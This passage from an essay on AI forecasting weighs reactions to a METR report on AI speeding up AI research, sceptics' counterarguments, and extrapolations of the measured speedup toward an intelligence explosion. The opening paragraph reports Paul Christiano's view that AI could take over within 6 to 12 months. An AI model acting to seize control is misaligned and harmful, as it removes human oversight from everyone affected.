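In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to the METR report. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting, and complained that they should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration.

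He also noted that many sceptics remained. Marcus had predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Within a year the AI Futures Project more or less did disagree publicly. Marcus may still be right, since a machine that excels at AI research might lack other abilities that he would require of AGI. Brooks's forecasts also imply that a sudden transformation in the next ten years is unlikely. In the spring, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted AGI in 2050, but that was before METR's report.

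Some people who took an intelligence explosion seriously had also expected it to come later. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trends. If METR is right, the trend at Anthropic changed about two months later. The sceptics' best reply is that METR measured test scores. Tests have clear goals and quick feedback, which much of AI research lacks, so scores could rise twice as fast without research becoming twice as productive.

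### Twice as fast is not yet an explosion

Even if METR's central estimate of a 1.9 pace is right, a year's progress would still take a little over six months, which is well short of an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Good coding assistants might also double a company's speed once and then raise it no further, whereas in an explosion the speed would keep rising.

Some evidence suggests that the speedup from AI was rising in 2026. As well as the figure of 1.7 for November, Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to a speedup of 1.2 in May. If both figures are correct, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it keeps growing by 0.5 every six months, progress will be 2.7 times the historical pace in November 2027. If it instead keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, progress will be nearly 10 times the historical pace by then, which most people would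 call an explosion.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether Brooks is right about the robots on his list, and a software explosion would not by itself show that Moravec's hopes for robots were justified. A new measurement in May 2027 would help more than another argument about either man's record. The speedup by then would be 2.2 under the steady version and about 3.5 under the compounding version, but margins of error as wide as METR's could make those two results hard to tell apart.
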